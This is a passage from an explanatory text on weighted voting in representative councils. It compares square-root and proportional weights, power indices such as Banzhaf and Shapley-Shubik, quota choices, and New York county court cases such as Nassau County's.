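where a and b are the same for every group. The fixed part, b, arises because a delegate's vote is also evidence about the common leaning. A yes from a small group makes it more likely that people elsewhere favour the proposal too, and this evidence is about as strong from a small group as from a large one.

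Suppose the common and local leanings vary evenly over the same range. With five groups, the best weights are proportional to each group's population share plus 1/7. Groups A to E get 34.6, 22.9, 15.3, 14.2 and 13.0 percent of the weight. These shares are close to those under the square-root rule, but for a different reason, since the people in each group are far from independent. With 27 groups, the same assumptions would divide nearly half of the total weight equally among the groups.

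The Electoral College's two extra votes per state give its weights the same structure. Kirsch and Toth say that, as far as they know, theirs is the first theoretical justification for that structure, but it doesn't justify the actual numbers. The Electoral College distributes about 19 percent of its votes equally. In the example with evenly spread leanings, that share would be right only if the common leaning varied about 13 percent as much as the local ones.

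If all groups lean the same way on every question, the delegates nearly always vote unanimously and the weights make no difference.

### Negative weights and other odd results

b can be negative, and the best weight for a small group can then fall below zero. Suppose the common leaning is always 0.1 in one direction or the other. Each group's local leaning is either 0.05 or 0.9 and is equally likely to point either way. For the five groups, the weights that minimise the deficit are then 62.9, 28.6, 6.3, 2.9 and −0.6 percent.

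Group E has a negative weight because its vote is evidence about the size of A's margin. When A votes yes in line with the common leaning, its margin averages 40 percent of its members, but when it votes yes against the common leaning, its local leaning must be strong and its margin is 80 percent. If E also votes yes, the common leaning is more likely to be in favour, so A's margin is probably smaller. In this example, that expected reduction slightly outweighs the support from E's own people.

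Kirsch and Toth say that negative weights would be absurd in public voting, because a group's support could turn a yes into a no and its delegate would have a reason to vote against the group's wishes. A council should therefore look for the best weights that are zero or higher. The calculation can still make sense for estimating public opinion from delegates' votes. Kirsch and Toth proved that negative weights never arise in the additive model if the common and local leanings follow the same distribution.

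The fixed part can also favour one side of a divided union. Kirsch and Toth consider two blocs of groups that tend to oppose each other. If the fixed part is positive for groups in the larger bloc, it is negative for those in the smaller one, and it is zero if the blocs have equal populations. A council that followed this formula would give a small state fewer votes for being in the smaller bloc, and its members would have good reason to reject the formula.

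Equal weights can also minimise the deficit if people vote by coin toss on some questions and all groups lean the same way on each of the others. When the groups share a leaning, their delegates agree and only the total weight matters. On the coin-toss questions, the margin in a direct vote is tiny compared with the population, so the council's margin should also be as small as possible. Equal weights achieve this because they make the delegates' votes cancel out best.

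This is a weak argument for equal weights. Equal weights keep the council's margin small on the coin-toss questions, but square-root weights would do more for total welfare. A council that cares more about choosing the right side than about matching the size of the margin should not adopt equal weights for this reason.

### Estimating cohesion from past votes

Instead of assuming how much people in a group influence one another, organisers could estimate it from earlier votes. Ballesteros, Mena and colleagues do this with the Curie-Weiss model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. In a magnet, each atom tends to align with the rest, and in the voting version each person tends to vote with the rest of the group. The probability of a particular set of votes is proportional to

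exp(βS²/(2n))

where S is the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes, and β measures cohesion. When β is zero, people vote independently. As β rises, lopsided votes become more likely.

To estimate β, organisers calculate the average of S² over past votes, then find the value of β for which the model predicts the same average. The group's weight is the average majority that the model predicts for this β. If two groups have the same population, the more cohesive one gets more weight.

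The model also connects the square-root and proportional rules. In a large group with β below 1, the average majority grows with √n, as it does for coin tosses, but is larger. At β = 0.75, it is twice as large. When β is above 1, the group almost always has a clear majority, which grows in proportion to n. At β = 1.2, a typical vote splits about 83 to 17.

Ballesteros, Mena and colleagues describe the exact calculation as requiring a lot of computation because the number of possible sets of votes doubles with each additional person. But the probabilities depend only on S, so grouping all sets of votes with the same S leaves only n + 1 cases. In *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure*, Ballesteros and colleagues offer a faster method for large populations, whose running time doesn't depend on n. However, this method can't distinguish between values of β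 close to 1, where the best rule changes from square-root to proportional.

Both methods assume that people in different groups don't influence one another, so they leave out the common leaning in Kirsch and Toth's model. They also need a record of how each group's members voted on many questions, which few councils have. And if weights depended on measured cohesion, leaders could gain votes for their group by discouraging dissent. It would be safer to use the estimates to choose one formula based on population and apply it to every group.

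### Do real voters behave like coins?

Gelman and colleagues tested Penrose's assumption with election results. If people voted by coin toss, the winning margin as a percentage of votes would shrink with the square root of the number of voters. They fitted a curve of the form

typical margin = c × n^k

to the results of US presidential elections in each state from 1960 to 2000. Coin tosses would give k = −0.5, and k = 0 would mean that large states have the same percentage margins as small ones. The best fit was −0.16.

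They repeated the test for both houses of US state legislatures, the US House and Senate, and European national elections, leaving out races in which the loser had less than 10 percent of the vote. In every case k was closer to 0 than to −0.5. A value of about −0.1 was roughly consistent with the data as a whole.

If a million voters in a state each chose by coin toss, each party's share of the vote would typically differ from 50 percent by about 0.05 percentage points. A good forecasting model that Gelman and colleagues describe was off by about 3.5 points in a typical state, 70 times as much.

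To find the cause, they removed the national swing from each presidential election and shuffled congressional districts at random to create imaginary states. In these states k was −0.494, almost exactly the value for coin tosses. The square-root pattern appears once the shared swings are gone. In real elections, people in the same state respond to many of the same events, so their votes shift together, and adding more voters doesn't cancel out those shifts.

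This changes a person's chance of deciding the group's position. Gelman and colleagues show that the chance is approximately

(probability density of the vote share at 50 percent) / n

Suppose a party's share of the vote is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. The probability density is then 5, so one person among n voters decides the result with probability 5/n. That is 1 in 2,000 for 10,000 voters and 1 in 200,000 for a million. Because this probability is inversely proportional to n, equal influence requires block weights proportional to n.

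With k = −0.1, the chance is inversely proportional to n to the power 0.9, and fair weights are proportional to population to the power 0.9. For the five groups, these weights are 42.3, 24.9, 12.9, 10.9 and 8.9 percent, close to the proportional shares. Gelman and colleagues hesitate to recommend a 0.9-power rule because proportional weights are nearly the same and easier to explain. They conclude that proportional weights are basically fair.

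### The case for assuming coin tosses anyway

Defenders of the square-root rule reply that a constitution shouldn't depend on how people vote today. Maaser and Napel describe this as designing the rules behind a thick veil of ignorance, where nobody can justify assuming any particular connection between voters. The economist Dennis Leech, quoted by Gelman and colleagues, makes a related argument from voters' rights that everyone is free to vote either way, so a measure of influence should count every combination of votes equally.

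Gelman and colleagues agree that weights should not follow temporary political patterns. Nobody, for example, proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes on the grounds that its elections are rarely close. But they argue that a model can treat all voters equally without making every combination of votes equally likely, since neighbours can be more likely to agree. They also argue that a pattern found in every electoral system they examined is a reasonable basis for a lasting rule.

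The appeal to ignorance is also weak because someone who knows nothing about a group's opinions doesn't know that its members are evenly divided on every question. The group might lean either way by an unknown amount, so large groups have the same range of possible percentage margins as small ones. This assumption leads to proportional weights. The coin-toss model instead requires near certainty that every large group will split almost exactly in half.

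The evidence is also limited because most of it comes from contests between parties or candidates, which can produce swings that a vote on a technical regulation would not. It also measures the size of majorities within groups without separating local leanings from those common to all groups. If much of the swing is common, Kirsch and Toth's results suggest that small groups may deserve somewhat more than a proportional share by the standard of the democracy deficit. That would be a reason to add a fixed number of votes for each group, but it wouldn't support Penrose's argument, which depends on people voting independently.

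### What to measure before choosing a rule

The most useful data are the percentage margins inside each group on past questions like those the council will decide. Organisers can average the margins for each group and plot the averages against population, with both on logarithmic scales. If the slope is k, weights based on the average majority should be proportional to population raised to the power 1 + k. A flat line therefore supports proportional weights, and a slope of −0.5 supports square-root weights.

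Suppose the average margin is 12 percent in a group of 10,000 and 9 percent in a group of a million. The average majorities are then 1,200 and 90,000 people, so the larger group's delegate should have 75 times the weight of the smaller group's. This corresponds to weighting delegates by population raised to a power of about 0.94.

A survey of 1,000 people in an evenly divided group would typically show a margin of about 3 points by chance. If organisers survey the same number of people in every group, this error makes the groups' percentage margins look too similar and favours proportional weights. They can largely remove it by subtracting 1/m from the average squared margin, where m is the number of people surveyed in each group. Margins of several points that remain after this correction can rule out square-root weights, but a survey of this size can't confirm them, because the margins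 that coin tosses would produce in a large group are too small to detect.

For policies on a scale, organisers should compare how much typical preferences differ between groups (τ) with how much people differ inside each group (σ). The two parts of the variance formula are equal when τ/σ is √(π/(2n)), which is about 1.3 percent for a group of 10,000 and 0.13 percent for a group of a million. Square-root weights are suitable only if τ/σ is well below these levels.

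Organisers also need to know whether groups tend to lean the same way. They cannot work out the right weights from how often the groups' delegates agree alone, because the weights also depend on the sizes of the majorities. Two delegates agree 67 percent of the time in the example that gave group E 13 percent of the weight, and 62.5 percent of the time in the example that gave it a negative weight.

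Organisers with records of both the delegates' votes and the popular margins can estimate the best weights directly. The weights that minimise the democracy deficit are the coefficients from a least-squares regression of the total popular margin on the delegates' votes, with each vote coded as 1 or −1 and no constant term. If there are few past questions, separate estimates for every group would be unreliable, and it is better to estimate only two numbers, a fixed weight that is the same for every group and an additional weight per person, and to require both to be at least zero.

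These measurements cannot determine whether the council should aim for the greatest total benefit or for equal benefit. Members should agree on the aim before they calculate the weights, because afterwards each will know which aim gives their own group more votes.

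## Checking how much power the weights give

In the five-group example, with proportional weights and a simple majority, group B has 25 votes and group E has 8, but they decide the result equally often, so they have the same voting power. This is because group A, with 45 votes, wins if any other group joins it, whether that is B or E, and loses only if all four others unite against it.

### Two ways to measure power

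The Banzhaf index counts how often each member decides the result. A coalition is a set of members who vote yes, and it wins if its weight reaches the quota. A member of a winning coalition is decisive if the coalition would lose without them. The five groups have 16 winning coalitions:

| Winning coalition | How many | Decisive groups |
|---|---|---|
| A and one other group | 4 | A and the other group |
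| A and two others | 6 | A |
| A and three others | 4 | A |
| B, C, D and E | 1 | B, C, D and E |
| All five | 1 | none |

A is decisive 14 times and each of the others twice, which makes 22 in total. A member's Banzhaf index is

(times the member is decisive) / (times all members are decisive)

This gives A 14/22, or 63.6 percent, and each other group 2/22, or 9.1 percent. A has 45 percent of the people, and B has 25 percent.

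The index gives each group's share of power. A group's count divided by 16, the number of ways the other four can vote, gives how often it decides the outcome. If every combination of votes is equally likely, A decides 87.5 percent of the time and B 12.5 percent. A group gets its way whenever it is decisive and half of the time otherwise. That is why people in A got the result they wanted 93.8 percent of the time under proportional weights, and people in the other groups 56.3 percent.

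Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different count in 1954. In the Shapley-Shubik index, members join a coalition one at a time, and the member whose weight brings the coalition up to the quota decides. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which it decides. A decides unless it joins first or last, so it decides in three positions out of five, or 60 percent of the orders. The other four groups have equal power, so each gets 10 percent.

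The Banzhaf index assumes that all combinations of votes are equally likely, as if each representative voted by tossing a fair coin. The Shapley-Shubik index instead assumes that all coalition sizes are equally likely, as if some proposals were popular with everyone and others with nobody.

The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices often give similar results in a small council but can differ widely in a large one. Petróczy considers a member with 20 percent of the weight and many tiny members who share the rest equally. With 300 tiny members and a simple majority, the large member has a Banzhaf index of 99.9 percent and a Shapley-Shubik index of about 25 percent. The Banzhaf index corresponds to each tiny member voting by coin toss, so they split almost evenly and the large member nearly always decides. The Shapley-Shubik index corresponds to the share of tiny members in favor being equally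 likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. The large member then decides only when that share is between 37.5 and 62.5 percent, which happens a quarter of the time.

### Raising the quota

Suppose the five groups keep their weights but a proposal now needs 60 votes. A can no longer win with C, D or E alone, though it still can with B alone. The other four groups together have only 55 votes, so no proposal can pass without A.

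Twelve coalitions now win. A is decisive in all of them, B in four, and C, D and E in two each, so the total is again 22.

| Group | Share of people | Banzhaf, majority | Banzhaf, quota 60 | Shapley-Shubik, majority | Shapley-Shubik, quota 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 63.6% | 54.5% | 60% | 65% |
| B | 25% | 9.1% | 18.2% | 10% | 15% |
| C | 12% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 10% | 6.7% |
| D | 10% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 10% | 6.7% |
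| E | 8% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 10% | 6.7% |

The higher quota brings power closer to population when power is measured by the Banzhaf index. The gaps between the two, added up over the five groups, fall from 39 percentage points to 21. They rise from 34 to 40 under the Shapley-Shubik index, because A's new veto adds more to its measured power under that index. Organisers should therefore choose an index before adjusting the rules, and report a veto separately whichever index they use.

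The change also stops four combinations of groups from passing a proposal, even though each contains between 53 and 57 percent of the people, which would be enough in a direct vote.

### Votes that never count

A member can have votes but no power. Petróczy mentions the best-known case, Luxembourg in the Council of what is now the European Union, from 1958 to 1972. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes, so Luxembourg's vote could make the difference only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour. That was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

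With a quota of 11, Luxembourg's vote would have decided the outcome whenever the other members cast exactly 10 votes in favour, which happens in 6 of the 32 ways they could vote. Belgium's vote would also have been decisive in 6 of 32, although Belgium had twice as many votes. Changing the quota by one vote would have taken Luxembourg from having no power to having as much as Belgium.

Banzhaf made the same point about Nassau County, on Long Island in New York, in his 1965 law review article *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*. The county's board had six supervisors, including two from the town of Hempstead. Lumen Learning's *Weighted Voting*, a teaching text, gives the usual version of his example, with 31 votes for each Hempstead supervisor, 28 for Oyster Bay, 21 for North Hempstead and 2 each for Long Beach and Glen Cove. A majority of the 115 votes is 58. Any two of the three largest members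 have at least 59, while any one of them has at most 56 even with all three smaller members. The votes of North Hempstead, Long Beach and Glen Cove therefore can never change the result.

These familiar weights conflict with the county's charter, which did not allow any town's supervisors to cast more than half of the votes. The New York Supreme Court, in *Franklin v. Krause* (1972), described the rule in force since 1939 as one vote for every 10,000 residents, subject to that limit. With 31 votes each, Hempstead's two supervisors would have had 53.9 percent of the votes, so either the weights are wrong or the board was breaking its charter. The New York Court of Appeals, in *Franklin v. Mandeville* (1970), put Hempstead's share at 49.6 percent.

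The difference affects Banzhaf's conclusion. Suppose the other four supervisors had the votes in the usual example and Hempstead's two had 26 each, the most the charter would allow. A majority would then be 53 of 105 votes. Hempstead's supervisors would need one more member to pass a proposal, and Oyster Bay could pass one with the three smaller members. Each of the three would then have 3.8 percent of the power instead of none. But North Hempstead had about 16 percent of the county's people, so its power would still have been far too low.

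### The New York cases

Banzhaf's article soon influenced the courts. In 1967 two rural counties, Washington and Saratoga, were trying to replace boards on which every town had one vote. Washington County's towns ranged from 426 to 11,012 people. The county's plan gave supervisors one vote for every 279 residents and added supervisors for the largest towns.

In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), the New York Court of Appeals rejected both counties' plans because neither board had shown how much power its weights would give each member. The court held that a representative's chance of casting the decisive vote should roughly match the share of the population they represent, so a member who represents 5 percent of the people should have about 5 percent of the power. The test covers only voting power, so a supervisor may still have extra influence through expertise, wealth or reputation.

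The court gave two examples of invalid plans. In one, a member who represents 5 percent of the people can never cast a decisive vote. In the other, a member who represents 60 percent of the people casts 60 percent of the votes and so decides every question. The second plan can produce a different result from a direct vote of the people only if the 60 percent are divided.

Nobody could tell from the weights alone whether a plan passed this test, so the court required boards to supply computer analyses. Judge Breitel dissented, arguing that challengers should have to prove a plan unfair. He also thought the alternatives, a very large board or districts that merged small towns with big ones, could be worse.

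Nassau's problem was harder because 57 percent of its people lived in Hempstead. In 1970 the Court of Appeals struck down the limit in the county's charter that kept the town from having a majority of the votes. An analyst then tried over 2,000 combinations of votes and quotas, and the board adopted one with 130 votes in total that required 71 for a majority instead of 66. The last column of the table shows how much power the same weights would have given under an ordinary majority.

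| Municipality | Votes | Share of people | Banzhaf, 71 needed | Banzhaf, 66 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead (two supervisors) | 35 + 35 | 56.2% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| Oyster Bay | 32 | 23.1% | 20.4% | 33.3% |
| North Hempstead | 23 | 16.5% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Long Beach | 3 | 2.3% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Glen Cove | 2 | 1.8% | 5.6% | 0% |

Without the five extra votes in the quota, three municipalities would have had no power. The court documents list Hempstead's power as 54.6 percent, but a recount gives 30/54, or 55.6 percent, and the published shares add up to only 99.2 percent.

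Hempstead's two supervisors had 70 votes, one too few to pass a measure on their own. The New York Supreme Court, a trial court, objected that the plan still denied a majority to the representatives of most of the people. It also quoted an earlier judge's question about whether a legislator with nine times as many votes should be allowed to make nine times as many speeches. The county executive had vetoed the plan because it redefined "majority".

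In *Franklin v. Krause* (1973), the New York Court of Appeals reversed the ruling. It accepted that Hempstead still lacked a majority but said the law had become more flexible for local governments. An alternative based on multi-member districts would have needed an estimated 55 members. The court was satisfied with the gaps between power and population, which ranged only from −3.5 to +3.8 percentage points.

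The figures also depend on treating Hempstead's two supervisors as independent, although the same voters elected both. If the two always voted together, they would have a veto and could pass anything with the support of any one other member. Hempstead's index would then be 78.9 percent, and the other four municipalities would have 5.3 percent each, even though Oyster Bay had 13 times as many people as Glen Cove.

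After the 1980 census, the county gave Hempstead's two supervisors 30 and 28 votes and the other four supervisors 22, 15, 7 and 6. Passing a measure took 65 of the 108 votes. Long Beach's 7 votes gave it 5.77 percent of the power, while Glen Cove's 6 votes gave it only 1.92 percent, because Hempstead's supervisors together had 58 votes and needed 7 more, one more than Glen Cove had.

Opponents challenged this plan in federal court and disputed how to measure the gaps. The Second Circuit recounts in *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (1984) that the trial judge subtracted population shares from power shares and found a range of 5.26 percentage points. The opponents divided each gap by the municipality's population share and found a range of 132 percent, from Oyster Bay, whose power was 8.5 percent below its population share, to Long Beach, whose power was 124 percent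 above.

The opponents' measure is more informative about small members, because a gap of three points is minor for Hempstead but more than doubles Long Beach's power. The appeals court upheld the plan anyway, holding that the Supreme Court had settled the matter in 1974 when it dismissed an appeal over the earlier plan.

The Supreme Court undermined this approach in 1989, in a case about New York City's Board of Estimate, where the five borough presidents had one vote each although Brooklyn had far more people than Staten Island. The city wanted the courts to measure inequality with the Banzhaf index, but the Supreme Court called that "an unrealistic approach" and compared the number of people per representative instead. Eight Nassau voters relied on this decision in a new suit, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York describes in *Jackson v. Nassau County Board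 of Supervisors* (1993). After a court ruled Nassau's board unconstitutional, a legislature with 19 single-member districts replaced it in 1996.

### Adjusting weights to reach a target

Other New York counties still have weighted boards, and some adjust the weights to control members' power. *County Redistricting and Weighted Voting Systems* (LaVigne, Benjamin and colleagues, 2021) outlines the method for county officials. They start with weights based on population, set the quota, list the winning coalitions and work out how essential each member is to those coalitions. If a member's power doesn't match their share of the population, the officials change the weights and count again.

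An analyst lowers the weights of members with too much power for the population they represent, raises the weights of those with too little, and keeps the set of weights that brings shares of power closest to shares of population. Columbia County's largest town, Kinderhook, has 13.7 percent of the people and 12.5 percent of the votes. Reducing the largest town's weight in this way makes sense under simple majority rule, because the members with the most votes tend to have a larger share of the power than of the votes.

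The method works badly for a small council because few patterns of power are possible. If ties can't occur, five members under simple majority rule can have only seven patterns, whatever their weights. The pattern closest to the population shares of groups A to E comes from weights of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, with five of the nine votes needed to win. The Banzhaf indices are then 38.5, 23.1, 23.1, 7.7 and 7.7 percent. The gaps between power and population share add up to 22 percentage points instead of 39, but C now has as much power as B, which has twice as many people.

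These weights also bring back inversions. B, C and D can pass a proposal with 47 percent of the people, and B, C and E can do it with 45 percent. Of the 32 ways the groups can vote, 4 now give a result that goes against the majority of the people. With proportional weights, none did as long as everyone in each group agreed. Matching power more closely to population can therefore make the result differ from a direct vote more often.

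Walther (1976), in *An Analysis of Weighted Voting Systems Using the Banzhaf Value*, calculated new weights for four New York counties. She aimed to make power proportional to the square root of population, as Penrose's argument requires, whereas the courts required it to be proportional to population itself. In Saratoga County, the existing system gave the city of Saratoga Springs six times as much power, relative to the square root of its population, as the small town of Day. Her weights brought every municipality within about 3 percent of the average on this measure.

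But under her weights, representatives of 36 percent of Saratoga's people could pass a measure. The figure was about 42 percent in Schoharie and Fulton counties and 49 percent in Cortland, where the districts were nearly equal. Walther noted that one of the New York courts' concerns was that such minorities could pass measures.

### Choosing a quota

A council that can't agree on new weights may still be able to change its quota. The best-known proposal of this kind is the Jagiellonian compromise, which Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków put forward for the EU in 2004. Each state would have a weight proportional to the square root of its population, and a proposal would need a share of the total weight equal to

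½ × (1 + √(N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₘ) / (√N₁ + √N₂ + … + √Nₘ))

where N₁ to Nₘ are the states' populations. For the present 27 members, the quota is about 62 percent. This single condition would replace both parts of the double majority.

If members vote by coin toss, the total weight of the yes votes roughly follows a bell curve centred on half the total weight. A member decides the outcome when the others' yes votes fall just short of the quota. For a heavy member, the others' total varies less, because it leaves out the heavy member's own vote, the largest source of variation. Its bell curve is therefore narrower, higher in the middle and lower at the sides. As a result, heavy members decide more often than in proportion to their weights when the quota is near 50 percent, and less often when it is near unanimity. The two effects balance about one standard deviation above the middle, so the formula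 puts the quota there.

The same calculation gives a quota for any set of weights that add up to 1:

½ × (1 + √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₘ²))

The term under the root is 1 divided by the effective number of representatives, so a council with a larger effective number needs a quota closer to one half.

The bell curve is a poor approximation when there are only a handful of members. For groups A to E with square-root weights, the Jagiellonian quota is 73.6 percent. At that quota, only 5 of the 32 combinations of votes would pass, and power would match the weights less well than under a simple majority. The compromise also depends on Penrose's argument for square roots, so evidence that people in the same country don't vote independently counts against it.

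Petróczy looked for the best quota for the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), on which 191 countries vote. Each country has some basic votes, the same number for all, and further votes based on its financial contribution. Most decisions need half of the votes and some important ones need 85 percent. Petróczy kept the weights fixed, calculated every country's Banzhaf index at quotas from 50 to 87 percent, and measured the distance between power and weight in three ways:

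- the square root of the sum of squared gaps
- the sum of the gaps, ignoring their signs
- the largest ratio between any country's power and weight, whichever way round is larger

The first and third measures were lowest at a quota of 58 percent and the second at 59 percent. The general formula gives 60.9 percent, so it comes close for a body this large. (The formula as Petróczy prints it leaves out the squares, without which the quota would always be 100 percent.)

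| Quota | Power of the United States (weight 16.49%) | Power of Japan (weight 6.14%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.26% | 5.54% |
| 58% | 16.93% | about 6.3% |
| 85% | 2.90% | 2.90% |

If a proposal needs 58 percent of the weighted vote to pass, no country's power differs from its weight by more than about 3 percent of that weight. But only 26 percent of all combinations of countries could then pass a proposal, compared with about half under a simple majority. The study takes the IMF's weights as given, so it shows how to make power match them but doesn't assess whether they are fair.

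The index can mislead when a proposal needs 85 percent of the votes. The United States and Japan then have equal indices, but only the United States can block a proposal alone, because it has more than 15 percent of the votes. If every country voted by coin toss, a proposal would almost never get 85 percent. When one did, it would have hardly any votes to spare, so every large country that supported it would be decisive.

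For groups A to E with proportional weights, power changes in jumps as the quota rises:

| Quota | A | B | C | D | E | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 63.6% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 16 of 32 |
| 60 | 54.5% | 18.2% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 12 of 32 |
| 67 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10 of 32 |
| 75 | 40% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 8 of 32 |

Any quota from 71 to 75 gives the closest match by all three of Petróczy's measures. A two-thirds rule leaves E with no power.

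### What the indices leave out

Both indices depend only on the rules. They assume that members always vote yes or no and have no regular allies. These assumptions make sense for comparing rules meant to last for decades, but they make the indices a poor forecast for a council with stable alliances.

Groups C, D and E have agreed on the proposal throughout the example. If they always vote together, the council effectively has three members, with 45, 25 and 30 votes, and any two of them win. A, B and the alliance then each have a third of the power. A's share falls from 63.6 percent and B's rises from 9.1 percent, even though the weights and the quota stay the same.

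Organisers who have records of past votes can allow for alliances by counting how often each member's vote would have changed the result. They should still calculate the index, because past alliances may break up. Some of its findings hold whatever alliances form. A member whose vote can't change the result under any combination of the others' votes has no power, and a member with a veto can block a proposal however the others vote.

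Organisers may also calculate an individual person's power as Penrose did, by multiplying the person's chance of being decisive in the group by the delegate's chance of being decisive in the council, but this shortcut is not always valid. *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald, 2024) shows that it is valid if every vote at every level is balanced, meaning that whenever a set of voters is too small to win, the remaining voters can.

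Suppose three groups of three people each send a delegate to a council that decides by majority, and a delegate votes yes only if all three people in the group favor yes. If each person chooses by coin toss, a person decides the group's position a quarter of the time. The standard index gives each delegate a one-half chance of deciding the council's vote, so multiplying the two gives each person a 12.5 percent chance of deciding the outcome. The correct figure is about 5.5 percent, because each delegate votes yes only one time in eight and the other two delegates therefore split only about 22 percent of the time.

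### The order of checks

The American Mathematical Society's *Voting Games* uses a county of five cities to show how to carry out the checks. The cities have 70,000, 40,000, 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 people, and their representatives have 7, 4, 3, 3 and 1 votes. A proposal needs 10 of the 18 votes to pass.

1. List the winning coalitions. It is enough to list the smallest ones, which lose if any member leaves. Here they are the largest city with any one of the next three, and those three together.
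2. Look for members who appear in none of these coalitions, since they never decide. The smallest city is in none, so its 10,000 people have no power. Also look for anyone who can win alone or who appears in every coalition and therefore has a veto. No city does here.
3. Calculate each member's power and compare it with their share of the population, both as a difference and as a ratio. The Banzhaf indices are 50, 16.7, 16.7, 16.7 and 0 percent, and the population shares are 38.9, 22.2, 16.7, 16.7 and 5.6 percent.
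4. Change the quota or the weights. With a quota of 11, the indices become 44, 20, 12, 12 and 12 percent, so the smallest city goes from no power to twice its share.
5. Repeat the first three steps after every change. A quota of 12 gives 42.9, 23.8, 14.3, 14.3 and 4.8 percent, which is within about four points of population for every city. But the largest city now has a veto, and 7 of the 16 combinations of cities with most of the people can no longer pass a proposal.

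The county must then decide whether the closer match is worth the veto and the blocked majorities. If it isn't, the county can return to a quota of 10 and try other weights.

The number of coalitions doubles with each additional member, so listing them by hand soon becomes impractical. A computer can avoid listing them by counting how many combinations of the other members' votes produce each total. A member with weight w decides the outcome whenever that total is at least q − w but below the quota q. Organisers should run the count again whenever they update the populations, because a one-vote change in weight can give a member power or take it away.
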